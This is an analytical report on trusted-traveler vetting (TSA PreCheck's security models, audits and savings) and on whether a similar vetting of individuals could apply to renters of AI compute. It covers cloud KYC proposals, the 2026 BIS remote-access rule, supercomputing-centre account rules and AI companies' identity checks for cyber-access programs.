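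## Whether advance vetting of travelers improves security

Trusted traveler programs visibly save time, but it is much harder to establish whether they also make an attack less likely to succeed. No terrorist has tried to bomb an airliner in the United States for several decades, so there are almost no outcomes to compare. The evidence consists of mathematical models and a few audits of how TSA chose people for the faster lane.

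### When shifting effort helps

The argument for moving screeners' effort away from vetted passengers is older than PreCheck. Shaver and Kennedy made it for checked bags in *The Benefits of Positive Passenger Profiling on Baggage Screening Requirements* (2004). Sheldon Jacobson, who proposed free membership for frequent flyers, thinks heavy screening of everyone makes flying less safe because it uses resources that should go to high-risk and unknown passengers, according to the University of Illinois' *Researchers evaluate the efficiency of TSA PreCheck*.

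We can write the condition for this to work as a short formula. Suppose that screeners catch a share *D* of attackers when everyone gets the same screening. Once there is a program, they catch a share *T* of the attackers in the trusted lane and a share *U* of those in the standard lane. If *q* is the share of attackers who get into the trusted lane, the checkpoint catches more attackers than before when

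*qT* + (1 − *q*)*U* > *D*, or equivalently *q* < (*U* − *D*)/(*U* − *T*).

*U* rises with membership, since every vetted passenger frees some effort for the others. Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, model detection with a curve from search theory, on which each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. Screeners who spend *k* times the normal effort on a passenger then catch an attacker with probability 1 − (1 − *D*)^*k*.

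In their example, normal screening detects 60% of attackers (*D* = 60%), and half of all passengers are trusted. Trusted passengers get half the normal screening, which lowers detection in their lane to about 37%. The other passengers get 1.5 times the normal screening, which raises detection to about 75%. With these numbers, the program improves detection as long as fewer than about 39% of attackers get into the trusted lane. If 10% do, screeners catch 71% of attackers overall.

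The program therefore improves security only if members are less likely than other travelers to be attackers. If attackers were equally common in both groups, half of them would use the trusted lane and screeners would catch only 56% of all attackers, which is worse than having no program. This happens because screening has diminishing returns, so moving effort out of the trusted lane lowers detection there more than it raises detection in the other lane.

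TSA also has to shift the freed effort to the remaining passengers. If it cut staff instead, *U* would stay at 60%, and any attacker in the trusted lane would bring the average down. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) gives the same condition and adds that participation has to be high. A cloud company that barely monitors its customers would have little effort to shift.

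In their 2016 study of PreCheck, engineer Mark Stewart and political scientist John Mueller assumed about one attacker in every 100 million passengers, according to the travel news site Skift (2016). At that rate, TSA could assign PreCheck at random and almost no one it approved would be an attacker. Vetting therefore provides useful information only if attackers are rarer among the people TSA approves than among those it doesn't. Jacobson similarly said that "relative risk rather than absolute risk provides valuable information" (quoted in Ahl 2012, *Risk-based passenger screening could make air travel safer*).

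The program can also tolerate fewer mistakes if ordinary screening is good. With the same half-and-half split, the limit on *q* is 46% if screeners normally catch a quarter of attackers, but 31% if they catch 80%. The actual catch rate isn't public, and published estimates for the checkpoint range from 25% to 85%.

### Attackers who apply for membership

Jackson and colleagues examined how much of the benefit would remain if attackers tried to exploit the program. An attacker could join the program, trick or force a member into carrying something, or be a member who turned to terrorism after joining. The second possibility is a reason to keep screening members, so the model retains at least 25% of normal screening in the trusted lane. The risk from the third depends on how soon the agency notices the change, which recurrent vetting is meant to detect.

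Most of the analysis concerns attackers who apply. The model includes 100 attacker trips among 625 million passenger trips a year. In the main example, screeners catch 80% of attackers, so 20 get through without a program. The weaker of the two background checks below rejects 70% of attackers who apply and 20% of innocent applicants. The stronger one rejects 90% of attackers and 10% of innocent applicants. Rejected attackers go through the standard lane.

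| Passengers applying | Attackers applying | Get through, weaker check | Get through, stronger check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| 25% | None | 14.8 | 14.1 |
| 25% | 25% | 18.5 | 15.4 |
| 25% | All | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| 50% | None | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| 50% | All | 19.6 | 13.3 |

A result of 20.0 means that the best policy is to screen members like everyone else, so the program achieves nothing. High public participation helps a lot because it frees more screening effort. A better check matters most when many attackers apply to join.

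These numbers overstate the program's benefit because each is calculated using the best possible cut in screening for that situation. In reality, the agency wouldn't know how many attackers had applied. In some of the cases, a moderate cut improves security but a deeper one lets more attackers through than having no program. Jackson and colleagues therefore prefer designs that beat uniform screening whatever cut the agency chooses.

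PreCheck passengers were about a quarter of the total in fiscal year 2022, so the 25% rows are probably the closest to the real program. The right column is much harder to identify. TSA's refusal rate of 0.06% means that it turns away far fewer innocent people than either check in the model, but the rate doesn't show what share of attackers TSA would catch. The RAND researchers looked for evidence on how accurately background checks identify attackers and found no consensus.

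The model assumes that a rejected attacker suffers no consequences, which biases it against the program. A real applicant has to give the government fingerprints and a home address, which might deter some attackers and expose others. The model also assumes that attackers keep coming through the checkpoint however good the screening gets, which biases it in the program's favor. Some would presumably choose a different target, so Jackson and colleagues call their figures best-case estimates.

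An older objection to sorting passengers is that attackers can learn how the system classifies them from how it treats them. TSA tells PreCheck members outright that they have passed, so an attacker who is approved knows it, which would raise *q* in the formula. The objection would be very strong against a program that let members skip screening altogether, but it is weaker against PreCheck, whose members still go through the scanner and can't be sure of getting the faster lane on a given day. I expect it to matter more for automated sorting than for enrollment, since enrolled members have at least had to identify themselves.

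### Stewart and Mueller's model of PreCheck

*Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) places the checkpoint among 18 layers of security. Sixteen come from TSA's list of 21, including intelligence, police work, the No-Fly List, bomb-sniffing dogs, air marshals and passengers who fight back. The other two are the chances that the bomb is defective and that the aircraft survives the explosion.

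Each layer of security has some probability of stopping an attack, and an attacker succeeds only by getting past all of them. If the layers are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting past each one. For an undeterred terrorist organization, that chance is about 7%, so the layers together reduce the risk by 93.1%.

Stewart and Mueller model PreCheck as a change to screening at the checkpoint. They estimate that when half of all passengers use it, the checkpoint is nearly 40% less likely to stop a low-risk passenger and close to 30% more likely to stop a high-risk one, and its overall stopping rate rises from 25% to 30%. If that 30% is an average over all attackers, the rounded figures imply that about 85% of attackers go through the standard lane.

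An attacker still has to get past the other security measures, so a gain of five percentage points at the checkpoint lowers the chance of a successful bombing by only half a point, from about 7.4% to 6.9%.

Little data supports these rates. Stewart and Mueller set many of them by judgment, translating phrases such as "probably not" into 25%. The overall figure stays high even when they change the rates a lot, which is reassuring about aviation security as a whole, but PreCheck's effect is so small that a different assumption could reverse it. With detection at about 15% in the PreCheck lane and 32.5% in the standard lane, the checkpoint would do worse than before if more than about 43% of attackers got into PreCheck.

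Their 2016 study addressed this uncertainty more directly by allowing for mistakes in Secure Flight, the TSA system that sorts passengers before they reach the airport. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the study's summary in *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck*. With half of passengers cleared for PreCheck, the program improved risk reduction by 0.021% for lone attackers and 0.056% for terrorist organizations. Under most realistic assumptions the effect was positive, perhaps as much as 1%, and under the worst assumptions it was about −0.1%. Skift reported the gain as a full percentage point, which is the top of the range rather than the main estimate.

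The 2016 gains are smaller than the half-point gain from 2018, partly because the 2016 model also counted deterrence, which left less risk to remove. The 2016 gains shrank slightly, to 0.017% and 0.044%, when 75% of passengers used PreCheck. This is some evidence against the idea that security keeps improving as membership grows.

### PreCheck for people who never enrolled

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2014) describes two ways travelers could get into the PreCheck lane without enrolling. Starting in October 2013, Secure Flight used automated risk rules to score all passengers and gave some of them PreCheck for a particular flight. The number of people getting expedited screening then rose by about 300%. Under Managed Inclusion, which began in late 2012, TSA picked people at the airport for the lane who had no PreCheck mark on their boarding passes.

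Managed Inclusion used a randomizer to select passengers, behavior detection officers to watch them for suspicious signs, and either a dog or a swab test to check for explosives. TSA had tested these layers one at a time and judged each effective, but it hadn't tested the whole process. It intended to start doing so in October 2014 but couldn't give GAO a plan showing how or where.

The layers need to be tested together, because they may fail on the same people, and staff may do each job less well when they have to keep a line moving. Random selection also gives no information about risk, so the process depended entirely on the officers, dogs and swabs. The officers were a weak safeguard, because people are poor at judging deception from behavior. Stewart and Mueller recount that GAO reviewed more than 400 studies and found that people do this about as well as chance, or slightly better.

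DHS agreed to GAO's recommendation that it follow established methods in its tests, and GAO later closed its recommendations as implemented. In September 2015, TSA stopped using behavior officers and swab tests to send unenrolled travelers to PreCheck lanes, and used dog teams instead.

Managed Inclusion may have done little harm. In the 2016 model, sending a random 10% of standard passengers to PreCheck made little difference to risk and saved another $11 million a year. This makes sense if attackers are no more likely than other passengers to be picked, since 90% of attackers in the standard lane would stay there.

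### The felon with a PreCheck boarding pass

On June 29, 2014, a TSA officer recognized a passenger from news coverage. The passenger had belonged to a domestic terrorist group and served years in prison for crimes including murder and explosives offenses. When the officer scanned the boarding pass, it showed the passenger was eligible for PreCheck. The officer told a supervisor, who said to take no further action, and the passenger went through the PreCheck lane.

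The DHS inspector general investigated a whistleblower's allegation that TSA had improperly given a traveler expedited screening through PreCheck, and reported the findings in *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA PreCheck Improperly* (2015). The traveler had never applied to PreCheck and hadn't come through Managed Inclusion. Secure Flight's risk rules had cleared them. The rules' details are redacted, but Secure Flight compares information from airline reservations, such as name, date of birth and gender, with watchlists and other records. TSA couldn't produce the traveler's results because it deletes them within seven days of a trip.

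If the traveler had applied, TSA would have sent a preliminary refusal based on the convictions. The case is therefore evidence against the automated rules, not against the background check for members. It is only weak evidence for the background check, because a famous murder conviction is very easy to find.

The inspector general recommended that TSA limit PreCheck to known passengers from groups it had decided to trust. TSA refused, arguing that intelligence or law enforcement agencies would have put the traveler on a watchlist if they had thought the traveler posed an elevated risk to aviation. The inspector general replied that a passenger who isn't on a watchlist isn't necessarily low risk. TSA's argument has some merit, because an old conviction doesn't make someone a current threat, but it is hard to reconcile with TSA's own rules, which permanently bar anyone with the same convictions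 from joining.

TSA did accept a second recommendation, to clarify when officers can send someone with a PreCheck boarding pass to the standard lane. The officer in this case hadn't felt able to do so because the traveler wasn't behaving suspiciously. TSA had already sent out guidance on this in November 2014.

In April 2015 TSA also said it would give PreCheck less often to people who hadn't enrolled, according to Skift's *As PreCheck Hits Its Stride, TSA Dials Back on Randoms in the Fast Lane* (2015). Readers pointed out that the reduction was fairly limited, and Skift's *Lawmakers Look to Limit TSA Precheck's Low-Risk, Random Sample Program* reported that some lawmakers wanted to restrict the practice by law. All of this moved PreCheck closer to a program for people TSA had actually vetted, though the inspector general's main recommendation was unresolved when the report came out.

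### Savings in time and labor

The evidence for savings is better. The $110 million saving in fiscal year 2016 came as the number of TSA screeners fell by more than 1,500, according to DHS figures that Stewart and Mueller cite. TSA said that a PreCheck lane could handle twice as many passengers an hour as a standard one. These are the agency's own figures, but it can count screeners and passengers.

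An airport that turns standard lanes into expedited lanes for members may reduce total congestion but make the standard lines longer, according to Simon Business School's *Long Lines, Wait Times, & Public Welfare*.

The staff cuts may conflict less than they seem to with the security argument, which depends on shifting the freed effort to other passengers. On the RAND curve, lowering detection in the PreCheck lane from 25% to 15% reduces effort per passenger by about 44%. If half of all passengers use that lane, this frees about 22% of all screening effort. The $110 million was about 3% of the $3.5 billion checkpoint budget, so TSA could have kept the money and still had most of the freed effort left for the standard lane. In 2025, the Congressional Research Service still considered it unclear whether TSA had used the effort that way.

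The economic case also depends mostly on the savings. Stewart and Mueller assume a 15% chance each year of an attempted bombing by someone who isn't deterred, and a loss of $25 billion if it succeeds. A half-point reduction in risk is then worth about $19 million a year. They attribute half of PreCheck's labor savings, $55 million, to the fight against bombings, and estimate the benefit to passengers and airlines at up to $3 billion. PreCheck would pass their test even if it increased risk by half a point.

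Some of the favorable research comes from people who helped build the system. Albert and colleagues, including Jacobson, review the mathematics behind PreCheck, in which an agency assigns passengers to risk groups and decides how to use limited screening equipment as they arrive. Co-author Kenneth Fletcher was TSA's chief risk officer from 2014 to 2016. According to Chaffee's *What airline passengers want most* (2017), a principal architect of TSA's system also co-authored a 2017 study that favored more expedited screening. Their involvement is a reason to want independent tests of the assumptions, although it doesn't make the mathematics wrong and they know the system better than outsiders do.

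Covert tests could supply some of these values. If testers carried the same prohibited items through both lanes, TSA could estimate *T* and *U*, and repeating the tests after a change in staffing would show whether the standard lane had improved. These tests cannot measure *q*, because it depends on where real attackers would end up.

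## What one person can rent in compute, and what is checked today

TSA screens every airline passenger, so it never has to decide how much someone must fly before being checked. A program for compute users would need such a cutoff, because most people who rent an AI chip do nothing that warrants vetting. The main proposals set the cutoff at a certain size of training run, measured in FLOP. Whether it would ever apply to an individual depends largely on how much compute individuals can afford.

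### What a training run costs

Providers bill by the GPU-hour. To convert a training run into GPU-hours, we divide its total FLOP by the number of operations one chip performs in an hour:

GPU-hours = total FLOP / (chip speed × utilization × 3,600)

A chip's utilization is the share of its top speed that it reaches in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization it performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million GPU-hours, and a run of 10^23 FLOP about 69,000.

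| Size of run | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 6,900 | $21,000 | 4 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $208,000 | 33 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 690,000 | $2.1 million | 322 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $21 million | 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $208 million | 32,000 |

The $3 price is a round number for illustration, since real prices vary by provider, contract and month. At $2, the figures in the cost column would be a third lower.

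The other assumptions matter about as much. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimate that 10^26 FLOP takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million GPU-hours, which is nearly double the figure in the table. Their assumption of 34% utilization explains only part of the gap, and the rest implies a slower chip, at about 6 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Developers also use compute on trial runs before the final one. Egan and Heim estimate that total use is two to four times that of the final run, so a 10^23 project could cost $400,000 to $800,000 instead of $208,000.

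Frontier training is still out of an individual's reach. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and the few people who could spend that much would presumably set up a company and hire staff. But a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about as much as a modest house, and one of 10^22 FLOP about as much as a car. Many people could pay for runs of these sizes with savings, a grant or a small investment.

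Egan and Heim acknowledge that certain less advanced models, which don't need massive amounts of compute, already raise concerns about biochemical weapons and about help with targeted cyberattacks. They would leave these models to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to include them would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered one such case, models trained mainly on biological sequences, with separate reporting requirements that depended on the data as well as the size of the run.

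What one person can afford to train also grows over time. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide cap on training compute and expect better training methods to make any fixed cap outdated. If the compute needed for a given result fell by half every year (a hypothetical rate), a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^23 in ten years, even if chips never got cheaper.

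### What providers ask of a customer

Compute providers already collect a lot of information about their customers. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of three large clouds (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and three smaller companies that specialise in renting AI chips (CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda). The records can include legal names, phone numbers, government-issued ID, bank and card details, tax numbers, and the location and device used to log in.

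A privacy policy shows what a company may collect, which can be much more than it requires of everyone who opens an account. Heim and colleagues also describe the six companies together, so their list doesn't show whether the smaller firms are laxer. A small firm has fewer staff to check customers and may need each customer more, but it also has fewer customers to check.

Much of this information is easy to fake. A customer can give a false name and billing address or hide their location, and the provider may not notice as long as payments go through. Billing records are very hard to fake, because the provider itself counts the chips and hours.

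Providers' existing checks seem to be mostly about getting paid. Providers commonly limit how many chips a new account can start, and a customer who wants more has to ask. According to Egan and Heim, a customer who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to request them in advance and negotiate with a sales team. They think providers may already do something like KYC at that point to make sure the customer can pay.

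An individual's order for 33 chips for three months is probably too large for an ordinary new account but far too small for the negotiation Egan and Heim have in mind. Someone at the provider may review it, but a deposit will satisfy a reviewer who is worried about an unpaid bill.

U.S. companies also can't do business with people on the Treasury Department's sanctions list, so providers have a reason to check customers' names against it. This check can produce the same kind of false matches as TSA's name searches, and a cloud company has no fingerprints to resolve them.

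None of these checks amounts to a security threat assessment, because the provider doesn't search criminal records and a credit card payment wouldn't reveal a conviction for computer crime.

### What a provider can learn from use

A provider can use a customer's bill to calculate an upper limit on the FLOP they used, which Heim and colleagues call the theoretical compute budget. The provider can get closer to the real figure by measuring how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. Many providers already collect such measurements to keep their equipment running well.

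The same data can help a provider tell training from other work without reading the customer's code or data. A frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns while sending little to the outside internet. A model that serves users receives requests and sends answers all day.

In tests on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs each job used. Heim and colleagues doubt that the result would hold on a commercial cloud. Researchers mostly made such datasets by running the jobs themselves on a small range of equipment, and nobody was trying to disguise the jobs.

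Even 95% accuracy could be too low. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, ten of whom are training models that a regulator wants to know about, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would find nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 500 other customers. When looking for frontier training, the provider can avoid most of these mistakes by first excluding customers without an enormous cluster. That filter is useless for finding a 33-chip project, because many harmless projects are the same size.

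To find out what a model is for, the provider would have to inspect the training data or the model itself, which are confidential and which providers promise not to inspect. Some newer chips have a protected area that could let a customer prove a specific fact about a job, such as which dataset it used, without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues consider this promising but not yet proven in commercial use.

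### Two proposals for checking large customers

Egan and Heim would start their KYC checks at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. They expected this threshold to affect only a handful of models at the time. Providers would keep a running total of each customer's compute use, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks. The government would revise the threshold regularly.

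The provider would ask for the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It would then identify the key personnel and the beneficial owners, meaning people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, and record each person's full name, any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. The customer would explain in general terms what the compute was for.

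Some findings would go to the government, including a customer on a sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

This check applies to companies, and it covers individuals only if they run or own one. Egan and Heim give no separate procedure for a developer working alone, and at their threshold they hardly need one. They suggest combining their plan with "light touch" KYC for all cloud customers, which could include individuals, but they don't say what it would involve.

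*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers, besides keeping records, secure the models on their machines, verify what customers claim about their work, and restrict customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues use the 2023 executive order as their main example, including its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though they think checking smaller amounts could also help reveal people who divide a project among providers. To protect privacy, providers could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The proposal is aimed at customers who spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so it doesn't treat individuals separately either.

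Both proposals address evasion. Bank customers have long split up cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and a developer could split a training run in a similar way. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP by spending 30 days at each of three providers, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. No provider records more than about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but each rents the developer about 32,000 chips at once. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total.

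This doesn't work nearly as well against an individual. If the threshold were 10^23 FLOP, the same trick would involve 33 chips at a time, which wouldn't stand out at any provider. The providers would have to compare customer lists to catch it. Egan and Heim mention a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. It would need reliable identities, because a false name at the second provider would defeat it and a common name would produce false matches. Competitors who share customer information may also face antitrust problems.

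### The law at the end of 2026

U.S. efforts to regulate who rents compute have focused on foreigners. A January 2024 Commerce Department proposal would have required U.S. cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, regardless of order size. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP. In cases of malicious cyber activity, the government could have made a provider restrict service to a customer or a whole jurisdiction.

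The identity requirement is the closest U.S. policy has come to vetting individual users of compute. It would have applied to a foreign student renting a single chip but not to a U.S. citizen renting a thousand. In practice, citizens would probably have had to show some identification too, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking. A federal advisory committee on telecommunications criticised the requirement as ineffective against cyber threats, bad for privacy and harmful to U.S. providers' competitiveness.

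The proposal rested on President Trump's January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity and Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The part about AI training has therefore lost its original basis, and it is unclear whether Commerce still intends to finalize the rest.

Congress has tried a different approach, using export controls. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs those controls, regulate remote use of controlled chips as well as their shipment. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate still hadn't passed it in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes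 in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, BIS announced a rule meant to stop restricted customers from getting around chip controls by renting from data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects public comments.

The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide large amounts of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The requirement also applies if a data center that already has the chips starts renting them to these companies.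 Centers that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The cutoff is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed in the table, 750 H100s could finish a 10^23 run in just under four days but would need more than ten years for 10^26. The BIS rule therefore applies at a much smaller scale than the 10^26 threshold. It also counts capacity instead of total use, and combines the capacity of data centers that share work.

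BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of the data centers' KYC checks, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. A data center's refusal to provide this information is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS had already used KYC this way for chips going to China itself, as one condition in its January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, is that the recipient screen its users to prevent unauthorized remote access.

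These checks concern a company's nationality and ownership. As the law firms describe it, the license requirement applies to services for companies, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese citizen who rents chips abroad for a private project. It does cover someone who rents them on behalf of a Chinese company, because the rule includes access through an intermediary. A data center might have trouble telling these two kinds of customer apart, which gives it a reason to question individuals or refuse them.

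The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS once advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" was not subject to its export regulations. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new authority from Congress. It now says its October 2023 rule already prohibited supplying chips abroad to rent them to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deals contestable. A company that relied on the old guidance would have a decent argument that BIS changed the rule and is pretending it did not.

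### Whom a threshold would catch

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or the somewhat lower one that Egan and Heim proposed, would apply to almost no individuals. Even at 10^25 FLOP, which Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible starting point for a cap, a person would have to spend about $21 million to reach it, so a vetting program with that cutoff would have hardly any applicants.

A vetting threshold of 10^23 operations would start to cover individuals, such as a researcher with a large grant or a founder who hasn't yet registered a company. A threshold of 10^22 would also cover serious hobbyists and some people who aren't training AI, such as an animator rendering a film, because graphics and scientific computing can use the same chips.

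But lowering the threshold for training size wouldn't address the harm a person can do with a model that someone else trained. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, a user needs only enough compute to run it. AI companies can vet the users of their own services, but a person can run a downloaded model without an account with the company that made it.

As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (a number it learned in training) for each token, a piece of text that is often a word or less. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Renting eight H100s for 30 days costs about $17,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Chips often run less efficiently when they serve a model than when they train one, but even at 10% utilization, these eight would produce about 10 billion tokens, enough to send a million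 people a personal message of 10,000 tokens each.

All of that takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the 10^26 threshold. If the threshold covers only training, none of that compute counts toward it.

Egan and Heim leave this kind of use, called inference, outside their proposal. Heim and colleagues include large-scale deployment and note that compute limits how many copies of a model someone can run and how fast. They suggest that rules for deployment could also depend on whether a model has internet access and how much it can do without supervision. These seem like better signs of danger than FLOP alone, but a provider usually can't observe them from outside. In the example above, the provider would know only that eight chips were busy for a month and that someone had paid for them.

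## Vetting of individuals at supercomputing centres and AI companies

Commercial clouds mostly check whether a customer can pay, but public supercomputing centres vet every researcher who wants an account, and AI companies vet some individual customers who want a model's help with work it would normally refuse.

### Getting an account at two U.S. centres

The U.S. Department of Energy funds the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee. Both centres give accounts only to members of research projects, each led by a scientist called the principal investigator (PI).

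Applicants for a NERSC account name a project on the request. NERSC then vets the applicant, which usually takes less than a week, and the project's principal investigator must also approve them. The new user can set a password only after both steps.

Oak Ridge requires more paperwork. According to OLCF's *Documents and Forms*, the principal investigator (PI) of an industry project must sign an agreement before the facility will process any of the project's accounts. Each participant then applies for an account, and the accounts team asks the PI for approval. According to a 2013 copy of OLCF's *User Account Requests*, anyone who receives a login token (a small device that generates codes) must also go through identity proofing, and foreign nationals need a separate access request.

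For some machines, Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a notary verify users' identities. Its *Notary Token Verification Form* records the name and address of the person who holds the token. The notary's job is much like a PreCheck enrollment vendor's.

A flow chart from NCCS (2008), the Oak Ridge division that ran these machines, also includes restricted-party screening, which compares applicants with government lists of people and organizations that U.S. institutions can't freely deal with. A match stopped the application. Users had to reapply every year, whereas PreCheck members renew every five years. Oak Ridge may have changed these steps since then.

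Oak Ridge requires every account to belong to an active project, according to Cross-Facility Workflows' *Identity Management*. A researcher whose only project ends therefore needs a new one to keep access, even if nothing about the researcher has changed. Someone who no longer needs an account emails the accounts team and mails back the token, according to OLCF's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Citizenship and location

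In 2007 the supercomputing centre NERSC refused access to citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and barred anyone from using its machines on their behalf. Principal investigators had to report the citizenship of every foreign user, and NERSC considered stateless people case by case. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility also turned away applicants from countries on an export-control list, according to a 2020 copy of its policies.

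Other Energy Department laboratories have similar rules today. Idaho National Laboratory generally allows foreign nationals to use its machines from the United States or abroad (*High Performance Computing*). It bars people on the Treasury's sanctions list, citizens of sanctioned countries and anyone physically located in one. NLR, another department laboratory, has nearly the same policy and names the sanctioned countries.

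The Defense Department's High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP) also requires its approved users, including Americans, to get permission before using its machines while traveling outside the United States, according to HPCMP's *Visit Request*. An export exception lets most users carry their login tokens abroad, but it doesn't cover citizens of the embargoed countries.

These citizenship rules are easy to apply, but centres learn almost nothing about the individual from them. They exclude an Iranian dissident but admit a German with bad intentions. The rules exist because U.S. export and sanctions law applies to the centres, so they probably shouldn't count as evidence that citizenship predicts misuse.

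Being allowed to use a machine also doesn't entitle someone to learn how it works. Berkeley Lab, which hosts NERSC, says the centre's systems contain proprietary technology from the computer maker Cray that foreign nationals can't access without an export license.

### The project and the institution behind the user

A supercomputing centre already knows what the computing time is for when it vets a person. NERSC, for example, supports open research that scientists intend to publish and doesn't allow users to produce proprietary results. Its rules allow the centre, the principal investigator, the University of California and funding agencies to review how someone uses the machines, but that isn't evidence that they do so often.

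The PI also takes some responsibility for the user. If someone shares a password, NERSC disables all of that person's usernames. The PI or a project manager must then write a memo explaining why it happened and promising it won't happen again, and NERSC decides whether to let the user back in. NERSC would presumably be less lenient with a PI who kept having to write these memos, which gives PIs a reason to choose participants carefully.

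TSA does not require a colleague to vouch for a PreCheck applicant, and a cloud company renting chips to a stranger has no principal investigator to call. Supercomputing centres therefore show that vetting individual users can be routine, but they are weaker evidence that it would work for people without an institution to vouch for them.

### Identity checks at AI companies

An AI company's ordinary identity check establishes who the customer is and little else. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require verification before someone can use certain models or features through its API, which lets developers' software send requests to a model. The person photographs a physical government ID and may also have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to return under another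 account name.

A business gives OpenAI its legal name, address and registration details. OpenAI may check these against official records and screen the company for risk. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI introduced the API check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies.

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026 for what it called a small number of cases, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Persona, an outside company, compares the customer's ID with a selfie and checks that the selfie shows a live person.

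### Trusted access for cybersecurity work

OpenAI and Anthropic ask customers why they want help with cybersecurity. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to attackers as well as defenders, so both companies make their models refuse many cybersecurity requests by default. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of the Daybreak product line, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relax some of these refusals for approved users.

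| Program and tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on more capable models, plus specialised cyber models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
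| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized attacks on systems to test them, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

An individual applying for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer (KYC) check. OpenAI may ask what defensive work the applicant wants to do, and it also considers whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Members must log in with a physical security key, which helps protect a vetted person's account from theft, a risk the ID check doesn't address. OpenAI gave existing members until October 1, 2026 to get a key, a month later than Biometric Update had reported.

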